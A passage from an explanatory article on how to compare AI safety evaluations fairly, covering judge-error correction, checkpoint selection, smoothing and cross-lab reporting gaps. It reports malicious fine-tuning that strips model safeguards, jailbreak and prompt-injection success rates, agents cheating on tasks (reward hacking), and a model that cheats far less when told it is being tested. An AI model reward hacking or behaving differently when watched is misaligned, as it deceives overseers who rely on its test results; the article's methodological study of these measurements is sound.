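*corrected rate = (score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)*

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. For system B it gives (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 50 per cent. The error rates must describe the arm's outputs as a whole. B's 400 labels are split equally between flagged and unflagged outputs, so calculating the error rates from them without reweighting would give a TPR of 86 per cent and an FPR of 22 per cent. The "corrected" rate would then be about 60 per cent, almost the same as the raw score.

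The formula becomes unstable as TPR − FPR approaches zero, because it divides by that difference. When the difference is 0.6, a one-point error in the score becomes an error of 1.7 points in the corrected rate. When it is 0.1, the same error becomes 10 points. Errors in the estimated TPR and FPR grow in the same way.

Lee and colleagues value the method because it still works when failures are more common in one dataset than in another, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that it can fail badly when those rates differ. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. But one judge recognised 98.8 per cent of Qwen's correct answers and only 74.6 per cent of Gemma's, and its raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind Qwen.

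Correcting both models' scores with the error rates measured on Qwen's answers made this worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind Qwen with an interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model brought the estimated difference close to zero, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points because the grader's true positive rate on Gemma's answers was only 0.09 higher than its false positive rate.

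PPI++ did better. It starts from the average of the human labels for each model and refines it with the judge's scores, giving those scores less weight when the judge is poor. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the gap at 15 points, with an interval that still missed the true value. Fiedler advises researchers to report both error rates for each model, with intervals, and to weaken their claims when TPR − FPR is low or differs between models.

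Error rates may also fail to carry over from one set of outputs to another. On 859 labelled responses, the judge chosen by Maple and colleagues wrongly flagged 37.9 per cent of the safe ones and missed 16.4 per cent of the unsafe ones. At those rates, even a perfectly safe system would score 37.9 per cent, but the average score under attack in the benchmark was 18.65 per cent. The formula therefore gives an impossible failure rate of (18.65 − 37.9)/(83.6 − 37.9), or −42 per cent. The labelled set probably contained a larger share of hard-to-judge responses than the benchmark did.

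The correction based on flagged and unflagged outputs avoids this problem because the labels come from the arm itself. It also doesn't divide by a small number. If the judge is useless, both groups contain about the same share of failures, and the result depends almost entirely on the human labels.

Using human labels to correct a judge's scores is less reliable when failures are rare. Suppose the judge flags 2 per cent of a model's outputs and people find nothing harmful among 200 unflagged ones. Up to 1.5 per cent of the unflagged outputs could still be harmful, which would add about 1.5 points to the corrected rate. If the two arms' scores differ by only a point, researchers need many more labels on unflagged outputs before they can tell which model is safer.

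## Training curves evaluated or smoothed differently

Researchers often track a model during training by saving a copy of it (a *checkpoint*) every so many steps, running the same test on each copy and plotting the scores as a curve. To compare two curves, researchers usually reduce each to a single number, such as the final score, the highest score or the step at which failures began. Many of these numbers depend on how often the model was tested, so two identical training runs can get different results if one is tested more often than the other.

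### Peaks and low points

Suppose a model's failure rate stays at 10 per cent throughout training, and researchers measure it at every checkpoint with 100 fresh prompts. Each measurement has a standard error of 3 points, so some come out too high and others too low. A paper that reports the highest one will overstate the failure rate, and the overstatement grows with the number of checkpoints:

*expected peak ≈ true rate + m(n) × standard error*

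Here m(n) is the average value of the largest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100, which gives an expected peak of 14.6 per cent over 10 checkpoints and 17.5 per cent over 100. The expected lowest score is as far below the mean as the expected peak is above it.

| Checkpoints tested | Expected highest score | Expected lowest score |
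|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 14.6% | 5.4% |
| 100 | 17.5% | 2.5% |

The formula assumes that the errors are independent and normally distributed. Failure counts are slightly skewed, and an exact calculation gives peaks of 14.8 and 18.2 per cent and low points of 5.7 and 3.3 per cent. The independence assumption matters more. If researchers reuse the same 100 prompts at every checkpoint, an unusually hard set raises all the scores together, so they tend to differ less from one another. With a correlation of 0.75 between the errors, the expected peaks would be only 12.3 and 13.8 per cent.

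An arm tested more often therefore looks less safe if the paper reports its worst checkpoint and safer if the paper reports its best. The final score doesn't have this bias, because its expected value is 10 per cent however many tests the researchers ran before it.

Using more prompts per checkpoint reduces the problem. With 1,000 prompts, the expected peaks fall to 11.5 and 12.4 per cent. But some peaks are real, and adding prompts won't reveal one that falls between two checkpoints. If a model becomes dangerous for 50 steps and then recovers, testing every 100 steps has a 50 per cent chance of detecting it, and testing every 500 steps has a 10 per cent chance.

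### Maximum scores on Atari 100k

The best-documented case comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. Atari 100k is a benchmark of 26 video games on which an agent gets only 100,000 steps of practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) re-examined several algorithms on this benchmark, training each 100 times on every game.

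"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" describes averaging the scores from the end of training as the typical and relatively safe method. The papers on two newer algorithms, CURL and SUNRISE, used other methods. The CURL paper reported the highest of 10 evaluations during training. The SUNRISE paper tried eight configurations, with three runs each, and kept the best configuration for each game.

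Agarwal and colleagues then scored an older algorithm, DER, in the same ways. Under CURL's method, DER scored far higher than the results reported for CURL. The papers had made CURL look better than DER, but the new experiment strongly supported the opposite ranking. The choice between maximum and final scores changed the results by more than the actual difference between the algorithms.

A same-model test of SUNRISE's apparent improvement gave DER a dummy setting that had no effect, then kept the best of the eight identical "configurations" for each game. This reproduced much of the improvement. If run scores are normally distributed, the best of eight three-run means will exceed the true mean by about 0.8 of a single run's standard deviation, on average.

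Agarwal and colleagues argue that training an agent N times and keeping the best is a different algorithm from training it once. They are replying to a defence of taking the maximum, which is that people can do this in practice. The best of N runs is a single result for the N-run algorithm, so measuring its performance requires repeating the whole procedure several times. A fair comparison would also let the baseline keep its best of N runs.

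### Which checkpoint counts as the result

Researchers can introduce this kind of mismatch unintentionally, because software packages differ in which version of an agent they return. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) identified three rules in widely used packages. Stable Baselines3 returns the last version by default, but has an option to test the agent at regular intervals on separate episodes and keep the best version. Sample Factory and RL Games return the version with the best average score over recent training episodes, though earlier versions may have played some of those episodes.

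Two teams that accept their packages' defaults could therefore report the last version of one agent and the best-scoring version of another. These versions can perform differently because performance often falls as well as rises during reinforcement learning. Echevarrieta and colleagues studied one standard learning algorithm on seven simulated control tasks, with 30 random seeds for each. They found that common selection rules could miss the best version by a considerable margin, and recommend using separate episodes to choose a version, within a computing budget.

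A study can report results from the last checkpoint, which shows what a fixed amount of training produces, or from a selected checkpoint, which shows what a developer would get by testing during training and keeping the best version. Selection may be closer to what happens before a release. Either approach can support a fair comparison if both arms use the same rule and have a similar number of checkpoints to choose from.

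*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) is a safety study that mixed its rules. It tests defences against *malicious fine-tuning*, in which someone downloads a model and trains it on harmful examples to remove its safeguards. The researchers applied six defences to each of four models, then attacked every defended model and its undefended counterpart at three learning rates. They measured harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, on the same schedule of 21 checkpoints for every model.

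Before the attack began, the researchers chose a configuration for four of the six defences using a validation score that combined harmfulness and capability. For the other two, Booster and CTRAP, they took the final checkpoint of the defence's own training. A ranking of the six could therefore favour the four that had gone through selection.

The study's main finding does not depend on such a ranking. In all 72 attacks on defended models, the model ended more harmful than it started, by an average of 0.372. Selection on noisy scores could make the starting models look a little safer than they were, but it could not plausibly explain a rise that large, and the two defences without selection also weakened.

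The study's capability scores need more caution, because the researchers also used the 600 test questions to choose configurations. With 600 questions, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 2 points. Picking the best of ten equally capable configurations on that score alone would overstate its capability by about 3 points. Part of any later decline could then reflect a starting score that was too high by chance. This could matter for a decline of a few points, but not for the largest ones, such as the fall from 45.5 to 25.5 per cent when the attack used the highest learning rate on Qwen3 with the defence VAA.

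The choice between the peak and the final score also matters for the same attack, in which harmfulness reached 0.363 and then fell to 0.241. Sampling noise explains little of this difference, because each score came from 1,000 prompts and taking the highest of 21 scores has an expected overstatement of at most about 0.03. If one paper reported the peak for this defence and another reported the final score, the first paper's figure would be about 50% higher.

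An attacker who controls the training can save every checkpoint and use the most harmful one, so the peak harmfulness score may be the relevant one. But the attacker also needs a capable model, so the harmfulness and capability scores should come from the same checkpoint.

### When failures first appear

Some studies report how long a model lasts before it fails. Tests can only detect a failure after it has started, so testing less often makes the model seem to last longer. Suppose two identical models both begin to fail at step 510. Researchers will record the failure at step 550 if they test every 50 steps, but at step 1,000 if they test every 500. If failures are equally likely to begin at any point between tests, the average delay is half the interval, or 25 steps for the first schedule and 250 for the second.

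Noise can also trigger a threshold too early, and frequent testing makes this likely to happen sooner. Consider again the model with a constant failure rate of 10 per cent, and suppose that researchers declare a failure when the model fails on at least 15 of 100 fresh prompts. Each test has a 7.3 per cent chance of a false alarm, so the first one comes after about 14 tests on average. That is about 140 steps into training if they test every 10 steps and 1,400 if they test every 100. The same model therefore appears to last ten times as long when it is tested every 100 steps.

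Cancer researchers face the same problem with *progression-free survival*, the time until a patient's tumor grows or the patient dies. Doctors often detect growth at a scheduled appointment some time after it happened (Haslam, Gill and Prasad, 2021, *The frequency of assessment of progression in randomized oncology clinical trials*, citing Panageas and colleagues, 2007, *When you look matters*). If a tumor grows in week 14, scans every six weeks will find it in week 18 and scans every 12 weeks in week 24. If a trial used a different one of these schedules for each arm, progression-free survival would look six weeks longer in the arm scanned less often.

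Haslam and colleagues compared scan schedules across 182 comparisons from 163 published articles:

| Time between scans | Median progression-free survival, control group (months) | Median progression-free survival, treatment group (months) | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 8 weeks | 4.5 | 6.1 | 0.73 |
| 8 to 9 weeks | 6.5 | 8.9 | 0.74 |
| Over 9 weeks | 11.6 | 15.0 | 0.76 |

The *hazard ratio* compares the rate of progression or death in the treatment group with the rate in the control group, and a value below 1 favors the treatment. Patients with less frequent scans went much longer without recorded progression, but the hazard ratios hardly differed.

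Late detection can explain only a small part of the difference in months. Scanning every 12 weeks instead of every six would add three weeks to the average delay, but the control groups differed by seven months. Patients scanned less often also lived longer, and the recorded date of death doesn't depend on the scan schedule. The more likely explanation, which Haslam and colleagues also give, is that researchers schedule fewer scans for slower cancers.

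The stable hazard ratios suggest that a shared assessment schedule does little harm to a comparison within a trial. The study recorded one schedule per trial rather than one per arm, so it does not show that unequal schedules are safe. The European Medicines Agency (2012) lists assessment frequency among the issues researchers should settle in advance when they use progression-free survival.

In AI safety, the closest equivalent is the number of fine-tuning steps that a defence withstands. *TamperBench* (2026) repeats an observation that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers find that the best defences last only several hundred. Differences between the attacks are a more likely cause of this gap than differences in how often the defences were tested, which could not explain most of it. Infrequent testing delays the recorded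 failure by at most one interval, unless a noisy test misses it, so testing every 100 steps would not turn 400 steps into 5,000.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that small changes to the attack could defeat two such defences, TAR and RepNoise. TAR's developers had claimed that it resisted as many as 5,000 attack steps. Qi and colleagues attacked RepNoise with the original code and settings but shuffled the training examples, using five random seeds. At two learning rates, the most harmful of the five results was almost as harmful as an attacked model without the defence.

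Taking the worst of five runs is reasonable here because an attacker can repeat the attack and keep the best result. Estimating how much RepNoise helps against a typical single attack would instead require comparing the average over seeds in both arms.

The other problems Qi and colleagues list in how people run these tests are differences in training software, fine-tuning settings and prompt template. They do not list unequal checkpoint schedules, and Zloczower and colleagues used equal ones. Neither work therefore provides a clear example of a safety result that came from testing one arm more often, and the Atari case is still the strongest evidence for the problem.

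Many evaluations of these defences test the model only before and after the attack, so they don't show when it failed. In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) point out that a model that stays safe for 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end in the same state. They test models every 100 steps during a 500-step attack, multiply a safety score by a capability score at each test, and compare models by the area under the resulting curve.

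The area under a training curve depends less on how often the model is tested than the peak does, because errors above and below the true curve tend to cancel. Suppose one model's score drops from 1 to 0 at step 50 and another's drops at step 450. Averaged over 500 steps, their true scores are 0.1 and 0.9. Testing every 100 steps and joining the results with straight lines gives the same averages, but testing only at the start and end gives 0.5 for both models. A severe failure that lasts only a few steps barely changes the area, so a study of brief failures also needs the individual scores.

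### The last step or any step of an attack

Researchers face a similar choice with attacks that improve a prompt step by step. They can test only the final prompt, or test the prompt at every step and count the attack as a success if any version works. Beyer and colleagues call the first *single-trial* and the second *many-trial* evaluation, and they argue that papers must clearly distinguish the two. GCG is a single-trial attack, but Beyer and colleagues judged its prompt at every step in their own experiments.

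GCG ran for 250 steps, and the many-trial score counts an attack as successful if any of those steps succeeds. If each step had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, this score would be 92 per cent, while scoring only the last step would give 1 per cent. The real gap is probably smaller because prompts from neighbouring steps are similar and tend to succeed or fail together.

If an attack stops as soon as the judge flags an output, its final score is the same as its any-step score, because any successful prompt is also the last one. Sampling new outputs from that prompt would show how reliably it works.

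Scoring every attack by the any-step rule still leaves the comparison unequal, because some attacks produce more prompts than others. Beyer and colleagues used this rule for ten attacks in one experiment. AmpleGCG, which uses a language model to write attack strings, had 200 tries per request, a collection of human-written jailbreaks had 114, and the unaltered request had one. The unequal number of tries did little harm in their study because it compared two judges on the same outputs, but a ranking of the attacks would have favored those with more tries.

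A curve of cumulative success allows a fairer comparison, as with other adaptive attacks. Zloczower and colleagues cite advice from Carlini and colleagues (2019) to plot success against the number of steps and check that doubling the steps does not increase success. If the curve is still rising when the attack stops, the reported rate depends on the attacker's budget as much as on the model's resistance.

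### How smoothing changes a curve

Training curves are noisy, so plotting tools offer to smooth them. Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for tracking training runs, offers three methods and describes an *exponential moving average* as the default. Weights & Biases' *What formula do you use for your smoothing algorithm?* confirms that its formula matches the one in TensorBoard, another common tool. Each new point on the line combines the previous smoothed value with the latest score:

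*smoothed value = w × previous smoothed value + (1 − w) × latest score*

The weight w is between 0 and 1, and a higher weight gives a smoother line. At 0.9, the latest score counts for 10 per cent of the smoothed value, the one before it for 9 per cent, the one before that for 8.1 per cent, and so on. Three properties follow from these proportions:

- **Lag.** The average age of the scores in the mixture is w/(1 − w), which is nine logged points. On a steady trend, the line shows the value from nine points earlier.
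- **Noise.** Independent errors shrink by a factor of √((1 − w)/(1 + w)), to 23 per cent of their original size.
- **Spikes.** If the failure rate jumps by 40 points at one logged point and then returns to normal, the smoothed line rises by only 4 points.

The lag is measured in logged points, so it covers more training in an arm that logs less often. If one arm logs every 10 steps and the other every 100, the same smoothing weight produces a lag of 90 steps in the first and 900 in the second. Suppose both models' failure rates rise by 1 percentage point every 100 steps. The smoothed line will be 0.9 percentage points too low in the first arm and 9 too low in the second, so the second model will look about 8 percentage points safer.

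Smoothing also delays threshold crossings. If a model's failure rate jumps from 10 to 50 per cent and stays there, the smoothed line first passes 30 per cent at the seventh point after the jump, roughly 70 steps later in one arm and 700 in the other.

Different smoothing weights distort comparisons even when the logging intervals match. For the model with a constant failure rate of 10 per cent, the highest of 100 raw scores averages 17.5 per cent. With a weight of 0.9, the highest point on the smoothed line, excluding the start of the curve, would average under 12 per cent. A reader who compared a raw curve with a smoothed one could mistake the lower peak for a safety improvement.

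Early in a run, the smoothed line has few points to average. To stop these early values from being pulled towards zero, Weights & Biases divides each smoothed value by 1 − wⁿ, where n is the number of points so far. As a result, early points get less smoothing. The 40-point spike would appear as a rise of about 21 points at the second logged point, compared with 4 points late in the run.

When a run has more than 3,000 logged points, the tool smooths only a sample of them. If it kept 3,000 evenly spaced points out of 30,000, a lag of nine plotted points would cover 90 logged ones. The company advises users who need exact values to download the data and smooth it themselves.

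Redding's *Uniform Smoothing Is Better Than Exponential Smoothing* criticises the exponential method for systematic bias and prefers a plain average over a fixed number of points. But a plain average of past points lags too. An average of the last 19 points reduces noise as much as an exponential weight of 0.9 does, and on a steady trend both lag by nine points. Centring the window, so that it includes points from both before and after the plotted one, removes this lag. The running average and Gaussian options in Weights & Biases do this.

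A centred window has its own disadvantage, because each smoothed point includes later scores. When failures begin suddenly, the smoothed line starts to rise before they happen, so it is a poor guide to when they began.

### Giving both arms the same treatment

The simplest solution is to choose the checkpoints before training and test both arms at the same ones. If a study has already tested one arm every 10 steps and the other every 100, researchers can compare the arms only at the steps they share. If they still have the saved models, they can instead run the missing tests and keep all the existing results.

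Arms at the same step number have had different amounts of training if they process different numbers of examples per step, so it is better to match them by examples or by tokens of training text. Zloczower and colleagues plot harmfulness against the number of tokens the attacker has trained on. They also note that their early checkpoints come from a period when the learning rate was still rising towards its maximum, under a schedule designed for the full run. A model at step 300 of a long run may therefore differ from one at the end of a 300-step run, and researchers should not treat the two as matched.

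Researchers also need to decide in advance how to choose a checkpoint and, as with tuned settings, report its score on data they did not use to choose it. In the example with a constant 10 per cent failure rate, the best of ten checkpoints has an expected failure rate of 5.4 per cent on the prompts used to choose it and 10 per cent on fresh ones. When Echevarrieta and colleagues tested selection rules, they estimated the true scores from 500 starting states that they had not used for selection.

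When prompts are scarce, researchers can select a checkpoint using one half and report its result on the other, then swap the halves and average the two results. If this selects two different checkpoints, the average describes how well the selection rule works rather than how safe any one checkpoint is.

Researchers can easily check a reported peak by testing that checkpoint again on fresh prompts. If the model's failure rate was 10 per cent throughout training, a peak of 17.5 per cent should fall to about 10 on the retest. If the second score stays high, the peak was at least partly real. When a study measures how soon failures cross a threshold, researchers can retest the first checkpoint that crosses it and report the interval in which the failure began, such as "between steps 400 and 500". Reporting the interval lets readers see whether some runs were evaluated more often than others.

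Plots should show the raw scores alongside any smoothed line. Weights & Biases draws them faintly by default, but users can hide them. Reported numbers should come from the raw scores, or from a stated average over the same range of steps in both conditions.

When two arms have different logging intervals, researchers can give the exponential lines the same lag by setting

*w = lag in steps / (lag in steps + logging interval)*

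To give both curves a lag of 90 steps, the smoothing weight must be 0.9 in an arm that logs every 10 steps and 0.47 in one that logs every 100. These weights align the trends, but the noise shrinks to 23 per cent of its original size in the first arm and only to 60 per cent in the second. The sparser curve will therefore have larger random peaks, so comparing peaks also requires the shared checkpoints.

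## Comparing published results across laboratories and dates

When one study measures both conditions, a reader can check a single methods section for mismatches. A table assembled from several papers or system cards (the reports that developers publish with new models) may have results from a different team in every row. Each team chose its own prompts, number of attempts, judge and safeguards, so a comparison between two rows can involve several mismatches at once.

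Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". A claim that one company's model is safer than another's rests on the same kind of evidence, but the two companies may have used different tests.

### How mismatches combine

Two laboratories can report very different failure rates for a model that has a 5 per cent chance of complying with any harmful request on each attempt. If Laboratory A allows one attempt per request, leaves on a filter that blocks half of the harmful answers, and uses a judge that misses a fifth of the rest, it would report 2 per cent (0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8). If Laboratory B allows ten attempts, switches the filter off and uses a perfect judge, it would report 40 per cent (1 − 0.95^10), or 20 times as much. The extra attempts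 multiply the rate by about eight, switching off the filter by two, and the better judge by 1.25.

Differences in measurement can also hide a difference in safety. A model that complies 5 per cent of the time scores 5 per cent with one attempt, and a model that complies 0.5 per cent of the time scores 4.9 per cent with ten. Matching scores in two system cards are therefore weak evidence that the models are equally safe.

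A reader could sometimes undo these effects, but only if both laboratories had published the details.

### Missing details in the public record

In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) measured how often such details are available. They gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, reported by 30 organisations. The results came from public leaderboards, volunteers and the output of common testing software. The researchers matched up the model names, because one source may use "gpt-4" where another uses "gpt-4-0613". They then grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and checked each for the basic settings needed to rerun the test.

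At least one basic setting was missing from 96.5 per cent of the combinations. Temperature was missing from 93.9 per cent and the limit on output length from 95.6 per cent. For agents, the basic settings also included the evaluation plan and the limits on the run, and both were missing from every result. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6 per cent of them on average.

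Two laboratories may have used the same temperature without recording it, so a blank field does not prove that their settings differed. The setting may also appear in an appendix but be missing from the database. Reuel and colleagues describe the gaps as "properties of the public reporting record" and not of the tests. But someone comparing two scores from that record usually can't tell whether the settings matched.

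The audit also compared the scores that several organisations reported for the same model, benchmark and metric. The scores differed by more than 5 per cent in 94 of 181 such groups, but the paper notes that this threshold "ignores sampling variance", and on a small test chance alone will often produce a larger difference. If the threshold means five points out of 100, two teams' scores will differ by more than that about 70 per cent of the time when each team runs the same model once on the same 30 questions and the model has an even chance of answering each one correctly. With 1,000 such questions, this would happen less than 3 per cent of the time.

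The 181 groups are also only 0.4 per cent of all combinations, and benchmarks that several organisations report may not be typical. Among all pairs of model and benchmark with more than one reporter, only 7.2 per cent showed a difference above the threshold, probably because many of those pairs had no metric in common. Most pairs (98.2 per cent) had only one reporter, so nobody could check them for disagreement.

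### Attempts and safeguards in system cards

System cards contain more detail than leaderboards, but they don't always report the same details as each other. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined the chemical and biological tests in three reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report included some useful details that the other two lacked. Such details help someone reading about one model, but comparing models requires the same details for each.

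The essay *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* criticizes the same three companies more harshly. It argues that they put too little effort into drawing out what their models can do, and share too little for outsiders to tell how much this lowers the scores. If that effort varies between companies, the company that makes the least effort may appear to have the least dangerous model.

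Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), which summarises the company's recent system cards, shows how much results depend on test conditions even within one company. In the October 2026 summary for Claude Haiku 5.5, the chance that a prompt injection attack succeeded within 15 attempts was 7.1 per cent, down from 83.2 per cent for Haiku 4.5. A chart gives rates for one and ten attempts for Claude and rival models, with a note that the Claude models ran without the company's extra protections. The older model's score is on the same page, so readers don't have to take one from an older card that used a different number of attempts, as VentureBeat mistakenly did with Claude Opus 4.5.

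According to the note, three rivals, Qwen 3.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, were not tested on operating a computer through its screen. Attackers succeeded against Haiku 5.5 in 24.4 per cent of cases in that part of the test, compared with 4.0 per cent for tool use and 0.2 per cent for coding. If Haiku 5.5's overall rate of 7.1 per cent is an average of the three, it would fall to between 0.2 and 4.0 per cent without the computer tasks. A fair comparison with those rivals would use only the coding and tool-use results.

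A second test used an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained against previous Claude models. It made 200 attempts in each of 54 scenarios. Fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded against Haiku 5.5, while 58 per cent of coding attempts and 19 per cent of computer-use attempts succeeded against Haiku 4.5. Although both models faced the same attacker, its training may have made it more effective against the older one. An attacker trained against Haiku 5.5 might find weaknesses that this one missed. But attack success also fell sharply on the 15-attempt benchmark, so much of the improvement is probably real.

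How the tester reaches the model matters as well. Anthropic reports some results both for its API, the service that lets developers build Claude into their own products, and for its public chatbot, claude.ai. The API tests add no instructions, whereas claude.ai gives the model a system prompt. These are two of the measures from a test with 1,350 pairs of political requests:

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Change (points) |
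|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness, API | 86.2% | 97.9% | +11.7 |
| Even-handedness, claude.ai | 95.7% | 99.0% | +3.3 |
| Acknowledging other views, API | 45.7% | 41.4% | −4.3 |
| Acknowledging other views, claude.ai | 52.9% | 60.2% | +7.3 |

The newer model scored lower than the older one through the API on acknowledging other views, but higher on claude.ai. Comparing the older model's score in one setting with the newer model's score in the other would show either a rise of 14.5 points or a fall of 11.5, depending on which setting was used for which model.

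Some of the company's scores can be compared only within one table. In another test, an AI model reviewed about 4,100 simulated sessions for eight kinds of misleading behavior, such as dodging sensitive questions. Anthropic scored every behavior in every session, even where it was unlikely to come up, and advises that "the scores are most useful for comparing models with each other". For example, a model that dodged 20 of 200 sensitive questions would have a rate of 10 per cent on those questions but 0.5 per cent over 4,000 sessions. If a rival company counted only the relevant sessions, its model would seem far less honest even if it behaved the same way.

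### Corrections and new versions

Published results can also change. Anthropic released its system card for Claude 4 in May 2025. On 2 September it corrected the card's results for a test called Claude Code Impossible Tasks, with the changelog entry "Fixed incorrect evaluation numbers". The company had already published the correct numbers on 5 August, in an addendum for a later model, so for four weeks two of its documents gave different numbers. Any table that copied the original numbers will stay wrong until someone updates it.

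Scores from different versions of a test may not be comparable, even when every score is correct. MLCommons warned of this after changing the judge, prompts and attacks in its jailbreak benchmark. As with changed settings, the remedy is to rerun an old model on the new version.

Results with the same label can also have different denominators. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), an audit of 22 models on cybersecurity tasks, found that 37.1 per cent of passes involved cheating. Kouremetis contrasts this with the rates from two earlier audits, 0.3 per cent of logs in NIST's and 3.4 per cent of successful runs in the other. NIST's denominator includes failed runs. In Kouremetis's audit, models passed 41.5 per cent of tasks on average and 26.1 per cent without cheating, so passes that involved cheating made up about 15 per cent of all runs.

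That is the better number to compare with NIST's 0.3 per cent, but it is still about 50 times as high, so the denominator explains only a small part of the gap. Differences in the models, their internet access and the auditors' definitions of cheating could all have contributed.

### A dispute over seven chatbots

The difference between an API and a public chatbot became a point of dispute before the US midterm elections in November 2026. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a test of seven AI services, using questions copied word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Its founder, Gardner (2026), reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9 per cent of October's answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated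 one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

McQue (2026) covered the findings for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), reports that Anthropic objected that the testers had done part of the research through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The testers replied that they had separately checked Claude's API answers against its web answers and found them comparable.

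Anthropic's own results support the general point that the same model can behave differently through the API and on claude.ai. In the company's test of long conversations in which a simulated user tries to misuse Claude for election interference, Haiku 4.5 responded appropriately throughout 93 per cent of conversations through the API and 87 per cent on claude.ai. These results don't show that the API makes Claude look worse, because the API score was higher and the test measured resistance to misuse, whereas the dispute is about whether Claude gets deadlines and voting rules right.

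The testers compared the same model across settings, which is the right way to answer the objection. How much this shows depends on the number of answers they compared and on what they meant by "comparable". If they had compared 100 answers from each setting and found an error rate of one in three in both, the 95 per cent interval for the difference would still extend about 13 points in either direction. The API would then be unlikely to explain the whole 23-point gap between Claude and ChatGPT, but it could explain the 8-point gap between Claude and Copilot.

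Rerunning the test now might not settle the matter, because Anthropic also said it had recently changed Claude's default instructions on claude.ai to improve its responses to requests for voting advice. Stored answers from both settings, collected on the same dates, would be better evidence.

Other tests from the same autumn can't replace that comparison. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported in September that nearly a third of voting answers in another study were incomplete or outdated. October's lower figure of 13.9 per cent doesn't establish a rapid improvement, because the earlier study counted incomplete answers as faulty, while the later figure covers outdated or inaccurate ones. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) measured omissions on a different task. It analysed more than 3,000 guides from six chatbots and found that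 48 per cent of the time the chatbots failed to say which congressional district an address was in.

### Testing rival models on the same scenarios

Many of these problems disappear if one organisation tests every model. Gray Swan attempts this with its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which went online in December 2026. The company writes its own benchmarks, runs new models on them and keeps the test items private so they stay out of training data.

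One of its 17 benchmarks measures *reward hacking*, which here means cheating to complete an ordinary task. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent, and Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0 per cent. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives 4.1 per cent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

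This design gives the models the same scenarios, number of repeats and definition of the score. The agents may still have had different effort settings, tools or time limits, and any of these differences could change how often an agent cheats. The largest gaps between models would probably remain if these settings were matched, but the smaller ones might not, since changing effort alone moved Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate by 7 points on a different test.

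With only 25 scenarios, a few can also determine how the best models rank. An agent that cheated on every run of one scenario and never on the others would score 4 per cent, about the same as Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. For a model that cheats often, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, the standard error from the choice of scenarios could be as large as 10 points. Even with an error that large, Gemini clearly cheats more than Astra on tasks of this kind, but its 12-point gap from Grok is less certain.

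The tracker's benchmarks also cover different sets of models. Its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse include 54 models, while the reward-hacking test includes 20. In December it listed 16 results for Astra and eight for Neon, so averaging all of each model's results would compare the two on different sets of tests. The misuse scores give the chance of a break within one attempt, while Anthropic's prompt-injection rates cover 15 attempts. The two should not appear in the same column, even though Gray Swan helped create both benchmarks.

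The two Claude models that tied on Gray Swan's cheating benchmark scored differently on another one. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports average cheating rates of about 10 per cent for Fable 5.2 and 30 per cent for Opus 5.5. Nearly all of Fable's cheating came from two environments, so the choice of scenarios could account for much of the disagreement between the benchmarks.

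Fable 5.2 may also have recognized some of the tests. In one environment with a planted opportunity to cheat, peralice added a sentence telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The added sentence thus doubled the gap between the models, from 23 points to 46. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that identical scenarios can favor a model that is better at noticing a test. That model's low score would then be weaker evidence of how it behaves when nobody is testing it.

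## How to run and report a like-for-like comparison

Several organisations have published guidance on testing AI models. Most of it covers capability tests of one model at a time, so researchers have to adapt it for a safety study with two arms.

### What existing guidance asks for

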